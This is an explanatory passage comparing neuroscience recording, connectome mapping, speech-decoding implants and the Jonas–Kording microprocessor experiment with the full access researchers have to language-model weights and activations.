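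Microscopes can record more neurons but are slower. In calcium imaging, neurons carry a protein that glows more brightly when they are active. In *CortexCAM*, Cherkkil, Viavattine and colleagues (2026) used four miniature microscopes to image more than 9,000 neurons in freely moving mice. A laboratory described in Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* recorded over a million neurons across the mouse cortex. But such large recordings capture about two images per second, according to the review *Multiregion neuronal activity*. Chang and colleagues followed a mouse's change of plan in 2.5-millisecond steps, 200 of which would fit between two such images.

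| Method | Subject | Recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the new Neuropixels probes | mouse with its head held still | 1,139 neurons on average |
| CortexCAM | freely moving mouse | over 9,000 neurons |
| Light beads microscopy, the Rockefeller method | mouse | about 1 million neurons, at about 2 images per second |
| Implants for decoding speech, described below | human | signals from 256 or 384 electrodes |

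Large neuron counts often combine many separate recordings. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* reports 75,708 neurons from 139 mice. They were recorded over 699 probe insertions, usually with two probes at a time, so no one has observed all of these neurons working together.

An electrode in a brain picks up several neurons at once, so software has to infer which spikes came from the same cell. For the brain-wide map, the software sorted the spikes into 621,733 units, but only 12% passed the tests for being a single neuron. By contrast, a 200-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B produces 26.2 million hidden-state numbers, and a hook can label each one with its layer, token position and coordinate.

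Better probes will narrow this gap. *Multiregion neuronal activity* cites a theoretical analysis suggesting that electrode arrays may someday record most neurons in the cortex.

### What a wiring map leaves out

Researchers map the connections in a piece of brain by cutting preserved tissue into extremely thin slices, photographing them with an electron microscope, and tracing each neuron from slice to slice. The resulting map, called a connectome, lists the neurons and the synapses where they pass signals to one another.

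In 2024, the FlyWire project published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. That year, researchers from Harvard and Google published a map of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex removed during epilepsy surgery. The sample contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses.

The MICrONS project mapped a larger piece of mouse cortex and also recorded its activity. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that the map has more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Before preparing the tissue, the researchers imaged about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that this took 14 scans, so these neurons weren't all recorded at the same time either.

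A map like this shows which neurons are connected but not exactly what each connection does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, list some of what is missing: which chemical a synapse uses, which ion channels it has, and how its current depends on voltage. Llama-3.1-8B has about 16 times as many weights as the MICrONS map has synapses, and its file gives the value of every weight.

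An artificial network can fill in some of what the recordings lack. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a network that learned to predict how the MICrONS mouse's neurons respond to videos. Researchers can test such a network on far more videos than a mouse could watch. But what they find in the network may not hold for the mouse. Olah raised this concern about feature visualization, because a picture designed to activate a model of a neuron may contain details that the real neuron doesn't need.

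### Decoding speech from implants

Even a few hundred electrodes can be enough to decode words. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) worked with four people who had lost the ability to speak intelligibly. Three had ALS, which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles, and one had had a stroke. Each participant had four or six implanted arrays of 64 electrodes.

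The researchers compared attempted speech, in which participants try to speak, with inner speech, in which they only imagine speaking. In a test with seven words, a simple program identified 97.9% of the words that one woman, T12, tried to say aloud and 72.6% of those she imagined saying. Guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

To decode whole sentences, a neural network estimates the speech sounds from the brain signals, and a language model turns them into words. Researchers measure the result with the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. If someone imagines "I want to go home" and the program writes "I want go phone", one word is missing and another is wrong, so the rate is 2/5, or 40%.

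With a vocabulary of 50 words, the error rates for imagined sentences were 14%, 24% and 33% for the three participants tested. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, they ranged from 26% to 54% for two of these participants. Error rates are much lower for attempted speech. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported about 2.5% for T15, one of those two participants, with the same vocabulary size.

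Some of this accuracy comes from the language model, which assigns higher probability to plausible sentences. Models that describe activations can also add words that weren't in the signal. Kunz and colleagues avoided this problem in a counting test. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen without being told to use inner speech. The language model treated each number independently, so it didn't make upward counting more likely. The decoded numbers still increased during the trials, so the signals must have contained some information about the count.

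The researchers couldn't decode free thought. When they asked participants to think about a favourite film quote, for example, the program produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but the result was mostly gibberish.

An exact search like SIPIT's is impossible with a brain, because nobody can test a person's brain on 50,000 candidate words and expect one exact match. Brain signals also drift, so Kunz and colleagues had to mix attempted and imagined words in the same session to check whether the brain's average activity differs between them. It does, and this difference may help protect users' privacy. A program trained only on attempted speech can partly decode inner speech too, but in tests on recorded data, a program also trained to treat inner speech as silence mostly ignored it.

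### A processor with every transistor known

Recording more neurons doesn't necessarily explain what they do. The million-neuron recordings at Rockefeller showed continuous activity throughout the mouse cortex. Vaziri, who leads the laboratory, says this activity is clearly different from noise, but he doesn't know what the mouse uses it for.

To test whether complete access would solve this problem, Jonas and Kording studied a simulation of a processor, the MOS 6502, instead of a brain. The Apple I used this processor, and an Atari game console used a nearly identical one. The simulation shows the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, and it can run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

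Engineers understand this chip completely. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers, and these carry out a program's instructions. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard methods from neuroscience would reveal any of this structure.

They first imitated brain injuries, or lesions, by disabling one transistor at a time. They forced it to stay on and checked whether each game could still draw its first picture.

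| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Each transistor is part of a simple circuit, such as an adder, and none is specific to a game. A neuroscientist might still conclude that some of the 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors". Suppose Donkey Kong's opening instructions include an addition with a carry, and the other two games don't need one until later. Disabling a transistor in the carry circuit would then stop only Donkey Kong. The measured effect is real, but any other program that needs a carry would fail too.

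Jonas and Kording then looked at tuning, the neuroscience term for how a neuron's activity depends on a property of the outside world. They counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn. Some transistors were strongly tuned to a certain brightness, much as neurons in the visual cortex are tuned to certain images. But the five transistors they show have no direct role in setting the brightness. The correlation probably arose because different stages of a game used different circuits and also happened to differ in brightness.

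Analyzing the wiring was just as misleading. A program that groups neurons by their connections divided the transistors in one part of the chip into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. The transistors in some groups did have something in common, such as storing a bit, but the list of types didn't show how the processor works.

Another analysis tried to infer which parts of the chip influence one another from their activity alone. It used Granger causality, which compares two predictions of a signal Y:

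Yₜ = Σ aₖ Yₜ₋ₖ

Yₜ = Σ aₖ Yₜ₋ₖ + Σ bₖ Xₜ₋ₖ.

The first formula predicts Y using only Y's past, and the second also uses the past of another signal, X. If the second is clearly more accurate, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. The name is misleading, because X can predict Y without affecting it, for example when a third part of the chip sends an irregular signal that reaches X after one step and Y after two.

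On the chip, this method correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers when the chip ran Pitfall, and it wrongly found communication between two independent parts of the instruction decoder when the chip ran Donkey Kong.

Neuroscientists still use Granger causality. Chang and colleagues found many more Granger-causal links between neurons in different regions when their mice were licking than when they weren't. These links show that some neurons' activity helps to predict other neurons' activity but, as with the chip, they don't show that one neuron influences another.

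Jonas and Kording also summarized the activity of all the transistors with six underlying signals. Two matched the chip's clock, and another showed when the chip was switching between reading and writing memory. The method found quantities that the chip uses, but this didn't explain how the chip processes information. Likewise, a successful probe on a language model doesn't explain how the model processes information.

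A processor is very different from a brain, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge, and they recorded only the start of three games, so the experiment doesn't prove that these methods must fail on brains. They expect lesions would have been far more informative if they could have controlled exactly which instructions the chip ran. A program that only added numbers, for example, would have made an adder much easier to recognize.

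Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes artificial networks for such tests because they are somewhat more like brains than the processor is. But researchers can tell when a method gives the wrong answer about the processor because its design is known, whereas nobody has a design for a trained network.

### When a complete description explains little

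*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that the main difficulty is explaining how a network works, even with a complete description of it. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and the people who write such code understand it. Training then produces millions of weights. Anyone with the file of weights can inspect all of them and calculate any activation, but even an expert asked how the network tells a cat from a dog can do little more than point to the weights.

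Lillicrap and Kording think that people can understand a system only through a compact description, and that some tasks may not have one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go at the highest level, and any small set leaves out a lot of useful information.

The same may be true of recognizing images. At the time, researchers couldn't easily reduce networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people couldn't make sense of even the reduced networks.

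Lillicrap and Kording explain that the world is full of facts that don't follow from any rule. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A system that knows such facts has to store them, and a description of the system that leaves them out won't work as well. They recommend studying how networks and brains learn, because the learning rules and the basic structure are much simpler than what learning produces.

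Some neuroscientists hope for an intermediate description of the brain, like the one physicists have for a gas. Nobody can track every atom, but temperature and pressure are enough to predict what the gas will do. Lillicrap and Kording doubt this will work for brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

Their argument is about describing a whole network, but a single kind of answer may still have a short explanation. For example, the steps from city to state to capital are the same for Dallas and Oakland. The model has to store each city's state separately, and these facts have no separate memory addresses because concepts share coordinates. But the procedure that uses them can be short, however many facts there are. Researchers don't know how much of a language model works this way, because they have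 found satisfying attribution graphs for only a minority of prompts.

Lillicrap and Kording suggest a demanding test for a good description, which is whether an engineer could use it to write a powerful network directly, without training. Olah mentions a partial success, in which Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt a large part of an image network from scratch and inserted the rebuilt part into the original. Nobody has done this for a whole language model.

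### The brain's coarse map

Neuroscientists do have the advantage of a rough map of the brain, based on more than a century of anatomy and studies of brain injuries. Brain areas have similar roles in different people, so a researcher who records from the area that controls the mouth already has some idea of what the neurons there are likely to do.

A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *the case for radical optimism about interpretability* argues that this makes the details easier to work out. Long or widespread computations also use more of the brain's energy, which favours keeping them short and in one place. A language model uses no extra energy when it spreads a concept over thousands of coordinates. Lillicrap and Kording accept that strong modularity, a clear division into parts with separate functions, could make real brains easier to understand than artificial networks.

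Kunz and colleagues used brain scans and a shared atlas of the cortex to help choose where to place speech implants. In three of the four participants, electrodes in the lower part of area 6v, which controls the face and mouth, carried information about words whether the person tried to say them, imagined them, heard them or read them. Electrodes in one participant's hand area carried no detectable information about words. Each person had only a few small arrays, so placing them at random would probably have missed the right areas.

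The map has its limits, however. Electrodes in area 55b picked up inner speech in T15 but not in T17.

No atlas of this kind exists for a new language model. Its developers know where every layer and block is, but not what each will do after training. Some patterns recur across models, such as the two steps for assembling words from their tokens. Other features vary, such as the depth at which the J-lens becomes readable, so a researcher can't assume they will be the same in a new model.

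Researchers are also unsure how modular the brain is. Jonas and Kording warn that its division into areas may partly be an illusion, because careful studies have found very different responses within a single area. Researchers draw the borders mainly from anatomy and often disagree about them. Even a correct border doesn't show how an area turns its inputs into outputs, which engineers know for every part of the processor.

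Recordings from mice support this caution. Chang and colleagues could decode every detail of licking they tested, such as the position of the tongue, from most of the brain regions they recorded, although areas for movement and touch gave the best results. When the mice had to change direction unexpectedly, the signal appeared in the motor cortex before the superior colliculus, a deeper region that earlier work had identified as the main driver of quick corrections. Chang and colleagues suspect their result differs because their mice reacted to the absence of an expected touch, not to a touch. If so, assigning each area a single role would be too simple.

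### What cheap experiments can and can't do

Researchers can partly make up for the missing map by running more experiments. If a GPU could run SmolLM2-135M on a short prompt 100 times per second, switching off each of its 46,080 MLP neurons in turn would take less than eight minutes. The program can restore the model exactly after every test. A brain adapts to an injury, sometimes because other regions take over, and no two patients have exactly the same damage.

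Neurons that work together have to be tested in combination, which takes much longer. SmolLM2-135M has about 1.06 billion pairs of MLP neurons, and testing them all at the same speed would take about 123 days. The Transmitter's *Trading places* points out that, in the worst case, the number of experiments needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A group of 20 has 1,048,576 possible subsets, and a group of 40 has about 1.1 trillion. Researchers therefore use attribution graphs and similar methods to choose what to test, but these methods have errors of their own.

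The article, from an online magazine for neuroscientists, also warns that interventions can link a function to the wrong part of a network, and that a simplified description can fit the data it came from but fail on new kinds of input. It says neuroscientists keep using these methods mainly because nobody has found better ones.

Exact repetition doesn't solve this problem. The processor simulation would give the same result every time, but an observer could still wrongly conclude that it contained Donkey Kong transistors. To correct the mistake, the observer would have to run a different program that uses the same circuit and see that program fail too.

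A researcher who doubts the result of patching a language model's hidden state at "Dallas" can repeat the test with another city in seconds. A neuroscientist with a similar doubt might have to train an animal on a new task first, and by then the probe may no longer be recording the same neuron.
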